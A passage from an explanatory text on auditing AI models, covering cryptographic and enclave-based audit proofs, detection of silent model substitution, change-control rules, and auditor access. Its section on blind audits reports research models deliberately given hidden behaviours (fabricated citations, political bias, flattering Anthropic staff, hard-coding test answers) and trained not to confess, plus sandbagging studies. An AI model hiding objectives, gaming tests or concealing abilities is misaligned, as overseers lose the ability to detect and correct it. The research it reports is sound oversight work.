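FairZK avoids running the model on individual records. The owner proves an upper limit on the gap between two groups, calculated from the weights and from summary statistics about the population, such as census figures. For a logistic regression the limit is

score = 0.25 × |Σ wᵢdᵢ| + 0.5 × Σ |wᵢ|mᵢ

Here dᵢ is the difference between the groups' averages for input i, and mᵢ is the largest distance between any person's value and their group's average. The factor 0.25 is the steepest slope of the curve that turns z into a probability. The result applies to any population with these statistics, so the owner cannot tailor the model to one test set.

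However, the limits are very loose. The two-input benefits model has weights of 0.41 for an adult child and −1.20 for a guardian. If 20% of one group and 10% of another have an adult child, and 2% of each have a guardian, the largest distances from the average are 0.9 and 0.98. The score is then 0.01 + 0.77 = 0.78, or 78 percentage points, while the real gap in average scores is about 0.7 percentage points. Nearly all the excess comes from the second term, which allows for everyone being as far from the average as possible.

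In deep networks, the excess builds up from layer to layer. For three networks trained on the same income data, Zhang and colleagues report real gaps of 0.138, 0.095 and 0.007, and fairness scores of 98.4, 57.0 and 54.8. No real gap can exceed 1, so scores this high don't narrow the range of possible gaps. The scores rank the networks correctly, and Zhang and colleagues propose comparing them with the scores of public models of the same design. But such comparisons are crude, because the last two scores differ by only 4% although one gap is more than ten times the other. For a small classifier, the direct proof on real records gives an auditor much better information.

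Researchers have also made zero-knowledge versions of robustness proofs like those in the previous section. The example Zhang and colleagues cite took several minutes for a network with 130 weights.

### Proving explanations and training

An owner who has to explain decisions could use one model to decide and a more innocuous one to explain. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by proving that the decision and the explanation come from the same committed weights. It uses LIME, a popular explanation method that samples points around a case, runs the classifier on each, and fits a simple linear model to the outputs. An owner could also manipulate the explanation by choosing convenient samples, so ExpProof generates them from two random numbers, one that the owner committed to in advance and one from the customer. A variant that first searches for the nearest case with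 the opposite decision takes 4.85 minutes instead of about 1.2.

The proof shows that the owner ran LIME correctly, but LIME may still describe the classifier poorly. Yadav and colleagues warn that a developer can train a biased model to produce explanations that look harmless. They suggest a proof of training as protection against this.

In ZkAudit, a system by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, the owner commits to every training example and uses public random numbers to set their order in training. The owner then proves each training step and commits to the final weights. After that, an auditor can ask for any calculation on the data and weights, such as whether a certain copyrighted picture was in the training set, and the owner returns the answer with a proof. The auditor can thus get some of the benefit of outside-the-box access without seeing the data. But the proof does not show that the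 labels were right or that nobody had tampered with the examples.

Training needs more precise arithmetic than inference because each update is small, and each doubling of the scale factor, which sets the precision, almost doubled the proving time. At 47.5 seconds per image, one pass through 10,000 images would take five and a half days if the owner proved them one after another. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per batch of 64 examples for a network with ten million weights, using software for graphics cards. According to *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025), proofs of training can already be practical for logistic regression.

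Separate proofs for thousands of steps also add up to a lot of data. Kaizen, a system for deep networks, avoids this by making each new proof confirm both the current step and the validity of the previous proof. The last proof then covers the whole run, and its size doesn't grow with every step.

In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the owner of a language model proves that a committed checkpoint reaches a stated objective on data the auditor chose. The proof leaves out the training data. The prototype measures the main operations of a language model. A review by Scaramuzza, Quattrocchi and Tamburri (2025), *Engineering Trustworthy Machine-Learning Operations with Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, found that most research deals with inference, and much less with training and data preparation. Balan and colleagues knew of no system that linked every stage from raw data to served answers.

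### Secure hardware

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed-off part of a processor that encrypts its memory. According to *AI Identity* (2026), it protects the code inside even from the machine's owner. The chip measures the software it has loaded and signs the measurement with a secret key that nobody is supposed to be able to extract. An outsider can check the signature to confirm which program is running.

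*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) replaces the mathematical proof with enclaves. The owner uploads the encrypted model, and the auditor uploads the encrypted test program and data. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall result and signs a statement linking that result to fingerprints of the model, program and data. Later, a second enclave loads the model only if its fingerprint matches that of the audited model, and signs each answer it gives to a user. The owner never sees the test data, whereas an owner who builds a zero-knowledge proof of inference has to run the model on that data.

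Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1, a language model with eight billion weights. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (fragments of text) per second, about 10 percent fewer than the 2.04 produced on the same number of ordinary processor cores. A graphics card produced 202 tokens per second. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave and $0.12 on the graphics card, mostly because the prototype's enclaves could not use graphics cards. They expect a version on suitable cards to cost perhaps five times as much as unprotected use. Even the prototype is far faster than cryptographic proof for models of this size.

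In return, everyone has to trust the hardware vendor, which in the prototype was Amazon. A flaw in the chip or a leaked signing key could allow false statements, and researchers have found several attacks on enclaves. The parties can repeat the audit on hardware from several vendors and rely on the result they trust most. But each extra vendor increases the risk of a leak, because one broken enclave is enough to expose the model and the test data.

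An operator can also save money by proving only a random sample of decisions. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues describe a system in which the operator first commits to all its answers, so that it cannot change them after learning which ones the auditor will check. By the same calculation as in the search for rare failures, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of detecting another model that produced 1% of the answers. This works for an auditor who monitors the whole service, but a person whose decision was not sampled has no proof of which model made it.

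### When a valid proof certifies too little

A proof of a measured result covers only the audit data, so in the earlier example it does not show how the committed model treats anyone outside the 1,000 files. The auditor uses statistics to extend the result to other people, and the usual formulas assume that the data was chosen independently of the model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, a paper from July 2026, shows that results certified on data the owner knew beforehand can fail to hold on fresh data.

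The paper's remedy requires the owner to commit to the model before the auditor chooses data, and the auditor must choose it independently of both the model and its training set. The paper proves that a model that misses the requirement then passes the audit only about as often as it would pass an ordinary statistical test by chance.

Suppose a classifier is allowed an error rate of at most 5%, and the auditor draws 500 fresh cases and allows 25 errors. A classifier with a true error rate of 8% would make 40 errors on average and pass less than 1% of the time. One with a true rate of 4% would meet the limit but fail about 10% of the time. The cryptography does not reduce either risk, so the auditor has to choose a large enough sample.

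The requirement for fresh data rules out public benchmarks and test sets that the owner supplies. An owner who fails, retrains and commits again needs to be tested on new data, because the old cases are now known. The auditor should also limit the number of attempts. If an inadequate model has a 1% chance of passing each time, the chance of at least one pass in 20 attempts is 18%. Secure hardware makes it easier to reuse data, since the owner sees only the overall result. However, the owner can still learn something about the cases from repeated results on them.

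Fresh data can still come from the wrong population. New X-rays from the hospitals that supplied the training images would carry the same printed tags, so a pneumonia classifier that relies on the tags would score well again, and the proof would still be valid. The auditor has to draw the fresh X-rays from other hospitals.

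## Keeping an audit valid when the model changes

An audit describes one version of a classifier, but operators usually go on to retrain it on newer data, correct faults, or compress its weights to reduce computing costs. An operator who checks only accuracy afterward can miss that many individual decisions have changed.

### Equal accuracy, different decisions

Suppose a hospital's classifier sorts patients into two categories and is wrong about 10% of them, and the retrained version is also wrong about 10%. If the two versions make entirely different mistakes, they disagree on 20% of patients. Prediction churn is the share of cases on which two versions of a model give different answers. With two categories it equals

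churn = e₁ + e₂ − 2b

where e₁ and e₂ are the error rates and b is the share of cases that both versions get wrong. If the mistakes are independent of each other, b is 1% and churn is 18%.

To measure churn, the operator runs both versions on the same cases and counts the disagreements. The operator can use recent cases that nobody has checked, because this count doesn't require the right answers. With 1,000 cases and a churn of 20%, the margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points. The operator needs the right answers only to tell whether the changes are improvements. If a new version corrects 60 old mistakes in 1,000 cases and makes 40 new ones, accuracy rises by 2 percentage points, but 40 people get a wrong decision where the old version would have given them a correct one.

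Retraining a classifier almost always changes some of its predictions. Two of the photo classifiers that D'Amour and colleagues trained by the same procedure disagreed on 16% of ordinary test photographs.

Churn can invalidate an audit's findings when it affects groups differently. Suppose an auditor found that a classifier was wrong about 10% of men and 10% of women. If the retrained version is wrong about 5% of men and 15% of women, and there are equal numbers of each, accuracy is still 90% but the error rates are no longer equal. Low overall churn doesn't rule out a large change for a small group. If a group makes up 2% of the population, every decision about its members could change while overall churn stayed at 2%, so an auditor should measure churn separately for each group.

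Churn can also be zero even when the model's criteria have changed. For example, the old version may rely on a hospital's printed tag and the new one on a cloudy patch that appears on exactly the same X-rays.

### Detecting a change from outside

An outside auditor seldom has both the old and new versions, but can keep a record of the old one's answers. Many classifiers always give the same answer to the same input, so the auditor can send such a classifier the same 300 randomly chosen cases every month. This gives a 95% chance of noticing a new version that decides 1% of cases differently. Even one changed answer is evidence of a new version, unless the case is so close to the decision boundary that rounding on another machine could have changed the answer. Comparing scores can reveal smaller changes than comparing decisions, because retraining usually moves most scores slightly.

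Language models that write text are harder to monitor because they usually choose each word partly at random. Two answers to the same prompt can differ although nobody has changed the model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, therefore compare whole samples of answers:

1. The auditor chooses prompts. In the main simulations there were 25, each asking the model to continue a short passage from Wikipedia.
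2. The auditor collects an average of ten answers per prompt from the service and ten from a reference model, or 250 from each. The reference can be a copy of published weights that the auditor runs, or the same service at an earlier date.
3. The auditor compares answers to the same prompt, giving each pair one point for every position where both have the same token. The statistic, called the maximum mean discrepancy, is then D = (average within the reference sample) + (average within the service's sample) − 2 × (average between the samples).
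4. To set a threshold, the auditor draws two samples from the reference model, calculates D, and repeats this 1,000 times. The results show how large D becomes by chance. The auditor reports a difference if the service's D exceeds 95% of them.

For example, suppose two reference answers match in 10 positions on average, two answers from the service match in 12, and a reference answer and a service answer match in 9. Then D is 10 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 4. If both samples came from the same model, the three averages would be about equal and D would be close to zero.

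In simulations, the test's median detection rate was 77.4% across models with compressed weights or watermarks (hidden patterns that identify machine-written text). The test was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit numbers. When a model was further trained with a single pass through 1,000 programming examples, the detection rate was above 50% even on the Wikipedia prompts, which were unrelated to programming.

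In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial services from nine companies, which offered four of Meta's Llama models. A service failed only if its answers differed from those of Meta's weights at both full and 16-bit precision. Eleven of the 31 failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's services failed every test. In the published examples, three of its answers to one prompt named the same publisher and year, while the original weights gave more varied answers. One of its models differed from Meta's version about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did. All of Together.ai's services passed. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of that company.

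A failed test does not show what the company changed or whether the answers got worse. On programming tasks, D was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy (R² = 0.39). The results are also from 2024, so they are weak evidence of what these companies serve now.

### Better tests in 2025 and 2026

A provider that recognises an audit can answer it with the genuine model, and repeated or unusual prompts make an audit easier to recognise. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that sends each prompt only once and uses prompts that resemble ordinary requests. The auditor generates many answers to the same prompt with the reference model, then scores these and the service's answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens their tokens appear. If the service's answer scores higher than 87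 of 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.87. When the service uses the genuine model, the ranks from many prompts should spread evenly between 0 and 1. Zhu and colleagues report that this test detected substitutes more reliably than Gao and colleagues' test with the same number of queries.

The auditor also has to know which settings the service uses. Honest services differ in how much randomness they allow, whether they discourage repetition, and what standing instructions they give the model. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, presents a way to distinguish these differences from secret substitution of a cheaper model on some requests. For each answer, the auditor uses the claimed model's weights to calculate

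z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

The surprise is the sum of −ln p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability that the claimed model gives each token. The auditor then finds the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at which the z-scores of all the answers add up to roughly zero. This removes shifts that affect the whole batch. The auditor then counts the suspicious answers, which are those with a z-score still above 3. The threshold comes from simulated honest services with 16 to 19 configurations, so that unusual but legitimate settings do not cause many false alarms.

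The table gives detection rates for services that claimed to run the language model Qwen3.8-27B but used another model for 10% of 200 requests. The researchers simulated these services by mixing real answers from both models. Short answers had at most 30 tokens and used fixed settings, while long answers had up to 400 tokens and used the provider's default settings.

| Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
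|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, from an outside provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, from its developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |

An audit took 200 requests, less than 16 cents in fees and a few minutes on a graphics card. Across all 16 combinations of model, substitute and answer type, including those for a second claimed model, the median detection rate was 99%. On 26 real services that appeared honest, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9%. With short answers, adapted versions of the two older tests never detected the main substitutes at this rate when they had to tolerate the same range of honest settings. This comparison comes from TokenRhythm itself, so independent confirmation would be useful.

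The 0% result is a concern for auditing updates because the substitute was the previous release of the same model. An update also changes every answer rather than 10% of them, and the published results stop at 25%. Since the method treats a shift across the whole batch as benign, it might miss an update that shifts all the answers similarly.

Zhu and colleagues' test and *API-TAIL* both require the claimed model's weights. If the weights are secret, an auditor can still use Gao and colleagues' test to compare a service's current answers with its earlier ones, provided somebody saved the earlier ones.

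### Silent updates

A silent update is a change to a deployed model that its users and auditors are not told about. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) also counts changes to the software around the model as silent updates. For example, if a provider replaces the safety classifier that blocks certain requests to a chatbot, users may get different answers even though the chatbot's weights are the same.

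They examined nine companies that offer their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) and seven services that host models, such as AWS Bedrock. A list of 29 questions covered topics such as version names, change logs, retirement of old models and safety evaluations. The developers averaged 16.4 out of a possible 37 points, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8.

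| Practice | Developers, out of 9 |
|---|---|
| Offer dated or otherwise versioned model names | 9 |
| Publish numerical safety results | 7 |
| Compare safety results between versions | 6 |
| Permit outside benchmarking in their terms of service | 3 |
| List which version each general name currently refers to | 2 |
| Name the exact version they evaluated | 1, in part |
| Give outsiders a way to check that the served model is the evaluated one | 0 |

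A model's name often doesn't identify the version being used or tested. Developers could request "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while DeepSeek moved the name through ten documented releases. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 uses general names for the models it evaluated and does not say which of the dated versions available to customers produced the results. Anthropic came closest to linking its results to a specific version, since its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that evaluations used the final released version. But the report gives some results on dangerous capabilities as the maximum across several internal versions.

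The company that hosts a model can also change the model's behavior. Microsoft's Azure applies a content filter to GPT-5 by default, while OpenAI's own service does not. Replicate was the only host to identify each version by a fingerprint of its content, similar to the commitments in the previous section. An auditor can record the fingerprint and request the same version later, but without a proof for each answer, they have to trust Replicate to run that version.

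Contracts can prevent outsiders from checking. Cohere had the second-highest score, but its terms prohibit benchmarking. Five other developers restrict the use of their services for competing products, and Abraham and Bucknall think these clauses could also cover benchmarking. They recommend legally protecting good-faith tests for research or auditing.

The scores measure disclosure, not how often companies change their models. One person assigned the scores, and a co-author then checked the evidence without scoring the companies again. Access to Meta's service was limited for part of the study, which may have affected Meta's score.

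Abraham and Bucknall propose that the size and kind of change should determine what a provider must do. A new dangerous capability or a large shift in test results would require a full re-evaluation. A smaller measured drift in behaviour would require updated documentation, and a change to a component such as a safety classifier would require an entry in a public log. Their numerical thresholds are only illustrations. They also warn that providers could keep results on known tests stable while behaviour changes elsewhere.

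### Change plans for medical devices

In the United States, the maker of a medical device generally has to apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. For a classifier that is retrained on new data to improve it, this could mean a new application each time. A predetermined change control plan lets the maker describe future changes in one application. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can make those changes without applying again.

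The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the final guidance from August of that year, recommends three parts. The FDA's 2024 edition of the guidance, which this one replaced, describes them in detail:

- The description of modifications lists a limited number of specific changes and the reason for each. It also states whether software will make them automatically or a person will be involved.
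- The modification protocol explains how the maker will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the acceptance criteria before anyone has seen the results.
- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the tests in the protocol will control the risks. According to the FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), a webinar on the 2024 edition, it should consider the combined effect of the changes as well as each one separately.

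Suppose the maker of a pneumonia classifier plans to retrain it once a year on X-rays from additional hospitals. The protocol could require an AUC of at least 0.85 on new images from three hospitals that supplied no training data, and allow the share of pneumonia cases detected to fall by no more than 2 percentage points for any age group or either sex. The impact assessment could list the risk that the classifier learns to recognise a new hospital's printed tag, and state that testing on images from outside hospitals would help reveal this. The 2024 edition recommends that test data generally come from several sites that did not supply the training data.

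When the new version is ready, the maker checks whether the plan includes this change and whether the maker followed the protocol and met its criteria. If so, the maker records the result and releases the update. If the AUC is only 0.83, the maker can't release the new version under the plan and will probably need a new authorisation. The guidance is not binding, but a maker who departs from an authorised plan may break the law. The 2024 edition mentions seizure and court orders as possible consequences. It also recommends that makers tell users about each change, for example in a version history.

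A plan's strictness depends on its acceptance criteria. If the pneumonia plan required only a minimum average AUC, a new version could pass while making many new mistakes in women's cases. The maker could prevent some of this by adding limits on churn, overall and for each group.

Plans also leave much of the checking to the maker. Under the 2024 edition, the FDA does not intend to review again whether changes made under an authorised plan were adequate, even when the maker later applies for something else. The FDA does keep a fixed point of comparison for the many devices that reach the market because they are similar to an existing one. The new device has to match the version of the older device that the FDA reviewed, without later changes made under the older device's plan.

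### Substantial modification in EU law

The EU AI Act (2024) takes a similar approach to the classifiers it treats as high-risk. Before such a system goes on the market, it must pass a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which Article 3(23) defines as a later change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that either affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose.

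Article 43(4) also covers systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system and its performance do not count as substantial if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

Providers can easily describe some changes fully in advance. CAF, for instance, knows both sets of weights that its model will blend until March 2027. Nobody can describe the weights that will come from retraining on next year's data, so the provider can only specify the procedure and the limits on the result. The FDA's guidance explains how to do this in a protocol with acceptance criteria, while Article 43(4) specifies less of the method. The FDA also reviews the plan, whereas the Act lets many providers do their own conformity assessments.

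The European definition is difficult to apply to unplanned retraining. Whether the change is substantial may depend on whether it affects compliance, which the provider can't know without testing the new version. A provider that looks only at accuracy could miss a change in how the classifier treats different groups, and so miss its duty to reassess the classifier. Abraham and Bucknall similarly criticise the rules for general-purpose models because terms such as "substantial" rarely come with clear behavioural thresholds. The European Commission has suggested a threshold based on the amount of computation, but this threshold mainly covers further training and misses many changes to the software around a model.

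### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Correcting a classifier for bias also changes the model. *Inside Amsterdam's high-stakes experiment to create fair welfare AI* (Guo and Geiger, 2025) describes the city welfare department's years of trying to build a fair classifier for detecting possible fraud. Guo and Geiger carried out the investigation for MIT Technology Review and Lighthouse Reports, together with the Dutch newspaper Trouw. According to the Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged*, the classifier, Smart Check, gave each application a risk score based on municipal records such as family composition, income, assets and earlier welfare claims. Applications with high scores were marked for investigation.

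When tests of Smart Check showed biased results, the city revised the model and piloted the new version on real applications. *Inside Amsterdam's 'Responsible' Algorithm* (Rainforest Journalism Fund, 2025) reports that some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women, and that the city eventually abandoned the system. The pilot also did not show that Smart Check was effective.

Revising a model to remove a gap in error rates between two groups can open a gap between others. Suppose a model wrongly flags 14% of younger honest applicants and 6% of older ones, and 10% of both men and women. A revision could bring both age groups to 10% while the rate falls to 7% for men and rises to 13% for women. A developer who repeated only the test for age would think the problem was solved. This example does not establish what went wrong in Amsterdam, where the applicants in the pilot may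 also have differed from the people in the earlier data.

After a public records request, the city gave the journalists several versions of Smart Check and data on how it had evaluated real applicants. An outsider with several versions can run the same files through each and see which decisions a correction changed. This comparison is impossible if the operator has kept only the latest version.

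## Which access inspectors get, and what it lets them find

The journalists in Amsterdam could compare several versions of Smart Check only because the city shared them. Most outside inspectors have to work with whatever access the operator offers. Casper and colleagues report that, as of January 2024, the publicly known voluntary audits of leading AI systems had relied mainly on black-box access.

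### Whether queries are enough

Casper and colleagues consider black-box access too limited for a rigorous audit, partly because it makes searching for failures slow. Suppose an auditor wants to find a small change that flips an image classifier's answer. For a colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels, the auditor needs to know how the score responds to each of 3,072 values. With access to the weights, the auditor can compute all 3,072 responses in one backward pass through the network. An auditor who sees only scores can estimate them by changing one value at a time, which takes 3,072 extra queries for every step of the search. If the service returns only a category, most small changes have no visible effect. Faster query-based searches exist, but Casper and colleagues consider methods that use the weights more efficient, and more reliable for finding unusual failures.

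An auditor limited to queries also can't examine the parts of a system separately. If a platform checks content against a list of banned words before running its moderation classifier, the auditor sees only the combined result and may credit the classifier with content that the list caught. White-box access allows fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. Auditors of general-purpose models use it to check whether a model has a dangerous ability that earlier tests didn't reveal.

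With outside-the-box access, auditors can trace a fault to the data or to a decision by the developers. They can also check whether the developers tested the model on its training cases, which would make its score unreliable.

Cen and Alur, in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that any audit needs at least the ability to query the system, because the results describe the system itself. They add that the owner doesn't have to reveal the algorithm or the data, and that the same test still works after the developer changes the training method, so auditors can repeat it every year and use it on competing products. Auditors can also test a system before release and on situations that have not yet occurred, which records of past decisions don't cover.

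The two positions overlap a good deal. Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful, while Cen and Alur accept that they are not enough in every context and suggest adding the model's scores or other information where necessary. They differ over how much more access an auditor should normally get. Cen and Alur think access to the whole development process is often unnecessary, because an audit that has to work for many systems can't be tailored to each one. Casper and colleagues want deeper access whenever a system calls for closer scrutiny. They also want auditors to disclose the access they had, since a clean result from queries alone is weaker evidence than one from a full inspection.

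Part of the disagreement comes from how people define white-box access. Cen and Alur include source code, and they are right that code and training data leave open what the finished model does. But an auditor with the weights can run the classifier and send it every query that a black-box auditor can. Queries to the live service still have one advantage, because they test what people actually use, including any filters around the model.

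Cen and Alur compare an audit to a hypothesis test, which offers a way to decide how much access a particular audit needs. The auditor first states the claim, then asks what evidence could settle it. Queries can test whether a hiring classifier selects men and women at similar rates. They are a poor way to test whether any rare phrase changes its answer, and access to the weights would help with that. To check whether the developer tested for bias before launch, an auditor needs the developer's records.

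### Secrecy, privacy and security

Owners who refuse deeper access usually cite trade secrets, the privacy of people in the training data, or the risk that someone will steal the model. Public authorities have also claimed that disclosure would make fraud easier, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023).

Concern about fraud is a reason not to publish a model, but an auditor can examine one without making it public. A confidentiality agreement also addresses much of the concern about trade secrets, although it can't stop a thief who breaks into the auditor's computers. Black-box access has risks too, because someone who collects enough of a model's outputs can imitate it.

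When Google lobbied on the draft AI Act in 2021, it claimed that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated. It is somewhat persuasive for trained classifiers, because the code reveals little about the criteria the model learned, but it is not an argument against access to the weights.

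One compromise, which Casper and colleagues call de facto white-box access, keeps the weights on the owner's computers. The auditor sends a program, the owner's server runs it on the model, and the auditor gets the results. The program can calculate gradients, record activations or fine-tune the model, but the auditor isn't given the weights. The owner would have to check what leaves the server, because a program could print the weights. The auditor needs assurance that the server ran the program on the right model, which the cryptographic commitments and secure hardware described earlier can provide.

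Another option is for auditors to work on the owner's premises. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, a paper on general-purpose AI models, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call this the preferred format but say it is currently unfeasible. They therefore concentrate on remote audits, where attackers might steal the model or tamper with the evaluation. They recommend combining technical protection, such as secure enclaves, with physical safeguards and confidentiality agreements.

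These difficulties are greatest for the largest models, whose weights are worth stealing and which need expensive hardware to run. A hospital or welfare agency could let an auditor inspect a small classifier on a laptop in a locked room. Privacy is more likely to be the main obstacle there, because a useful audit needs realistic records of patients or claimants. Supervised access lets the auditor use those records without taking them away, but the owner can also see which tests the auditor runs and could prepare the next version of the model for them.

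### Blind audits of language models

Researchers can measure how much access helps inspectors by hiding a fault in a model and asking people who don't know about it to find it. In a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the fault was a hidden objective to exploit weaknesses in the scoring used for training. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found it.

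Four teams are too few to separate the effect of access from skill or luck, and a team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore used a software agent instead of human auditors, and 56 models instead of one. Each model is a version of the language model Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or subtly favouring Russia in policy discussions. They combined two methods of instilling each behaviour with two methods of training the model not to confess it, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

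The agent, built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model it was inspecting and set that model's standing instructions. In most configurations it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten possible behaviours, and it succeeded if one of them matched the real one. It ran 16 times on each model with each tool, for 896 runs per tool. The table gives its success rate with some of these tools. The helper is another language model that writes many varied prompts and returns all the answers.

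| Extra tool | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Chat | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with a helper | Black-box | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's next message, with a helper | Black-box | 53.2% |
| The auditor writes the start of the model's answer, with a helper | Black-box | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without a helper | Black-box | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Steering the model's activations toward honesty | White-box | 22.3% |

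The second tool is a black-box method that has the model write the user's side of a conversation, which can expose behaviour that ordinary questions miss. One of the hidden behaviours was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the model wrote the user's side, it invented users who claimed to work there. The agent then asked the same things while posing as users from different companies, and noticed the favouritism. With this tool, it found the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the white-box tools helped it find this behaviour.

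White-box tools helped with some models. The researchers had trained half of the models on invented documents that described the hidden behaviour, and half on conversations that demonstrated it. For document-trained models with the weaker training against confession, the agent's success rate rose from 40.2% without an extra tool to an average of 46.9% with the five white-box tools. For conversation-trained models with the same weaker training, the rate stayed at about 34%. For models with the stronger training against confession, white-box tools lowered the rate by 3 to 4 percentage points on average.

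A sparse autoencoder helped an agent inspect a model that was sceptical of laws on AI, but another method helped more. The agent identified the scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts using chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with the sparse autoencoder, which found features for AI governance and criticism of government. It succeeded in 15 of 16 when it could make the model continue raw text with a helper's prompts.

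The benchmark gives only partial support to the claim that internal access helps, but it doesn't show that access to the weights is less useful than a chat interface. Someone who holds the weights can use all of these tools. The most successful ones require control over the raw text that enters the model, which an ordinary chat interface doesn't offer. A law that granted auditors "black-box access" without specifying this control could leave them with the 35.5% version.

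The agent also made poor use of some evidence. One model cheated on programming tasks by hard-coding the expected answers, and the autoencoder found a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent still asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. A human expert might have investigated the feature further. When models were steered toward honesty, they often admitted to misbehaviour they did not engage in, and the agent wasted time investigating these false admissions.

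Sheshadri and colleagues did not test gradient-based searches, fine-tuning by the auditor or access to the training data, all of which Casper and colleagues count among the main advantages of deeper access. They also planted every behaviour deliberately, and note that such narrow additions may be easier to find than faults that arise on their own. The best tool worked especially well on the document-trained models. It had the model continue raw text, which resembles how those models learned the behaviour, and the agent using it succeeded on them more than 80% of the time. On the models trained on conversations and then trained more strongly not to confess, no tool raised the success rate by more than 2.1 points.

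Deliberate concealment can also defeat auditors with deeper access. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind exercise in which auditors tried to judge whether models were hiding their abilities. Auditors who could examine the models' activations were right in only one of five cases, and in two of five once they could also train the models. Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model and under standard assumptions, a developer can hide a flaw that no practical inspection would find, even with full access to the weights.

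### What regulators may demand

The EU's AI Act gives the public authorities that supervise products on the market strong powers to inspect classifiers. Under Article 74, providers of high-risk systems must give these authorities full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data, as far as the authorities need it for their tasks. Access can be remote where appropriate, subject to security safeguards. To see the source code, an authority must make a reasoned request and meet further conditions, including that it needs the code to assess whether the system complies.

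To test the classifier that made the decisions, an authority needs its weights or at least the ability to send it queries. An authority with only the code and data could train its own classifier, but because of underspecification, the copy might treat some people differently from the original.

This supervision is separate from the conformity assessment before release. The provider either carries out that assessment itself or has a notified body do it, which is an outside assessor that follows the procedure in Annex VII of the Act.

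The duties that authorities would check have been delayed. According to the National Law Review, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, including classifiers for employment, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the rules for AI in products already covered by safety law, such as medical devices, were delayed by 12 months, to 2 August 2028.

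Other European laws provide access in particular fields. The Digital Services Act requires annual independent audits of very large online platforms, and according to Tlaie and Farrell, the auditors can access source code and all relevant data. The Act also gives researchers special access so they can look for problems that regulators may not consider. Data protection authorities can test whether a system complies with privacy law, but Cen and Alur note that these authorities may handle personal data only as far as is necessary and proportionate.

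### What a rejected customer may demand

People refused something because of a classifier's output have a narrower right of access. In Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a 10-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too poor. An Austrian court found that Dun & Bradstreet, which produced the assessment, had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) by failing to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The court that had to enforce this decision then asked the EU's highest court what Dun & Bradstreet had to tell her.

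*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, explains that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which of her personal data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't understand it. It could be appropriate to tell her how far a change in her data would have led to a different result.

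Suppose a benefits agency checks every file that scores above 20%. In the two-input model from the first section, a household with an adult child and no guardian scores 25%. The agency could explain that without the adult child, the score would have been 18%, too low for a check. The household can then dispute the entry if the child has moved out. The explanation doesn't reveal how the model treats other households, so nobody could use it to prove discrimination against a group.

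The Court also ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or national court, which weighs the interests involved and decides how much the customer may see. The company is therefore not the only judge of its own claim to secrecy. The procedure also gives the contested material to someone who can check it, whereas a customer who receives an explanation usually has to trust that it is accurate. National law can't automatically bar access whenever a trade secret is at stake, and the ruling binds other national courts that face a similar question.

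### How outsiders obtained Rotterdam's classifier

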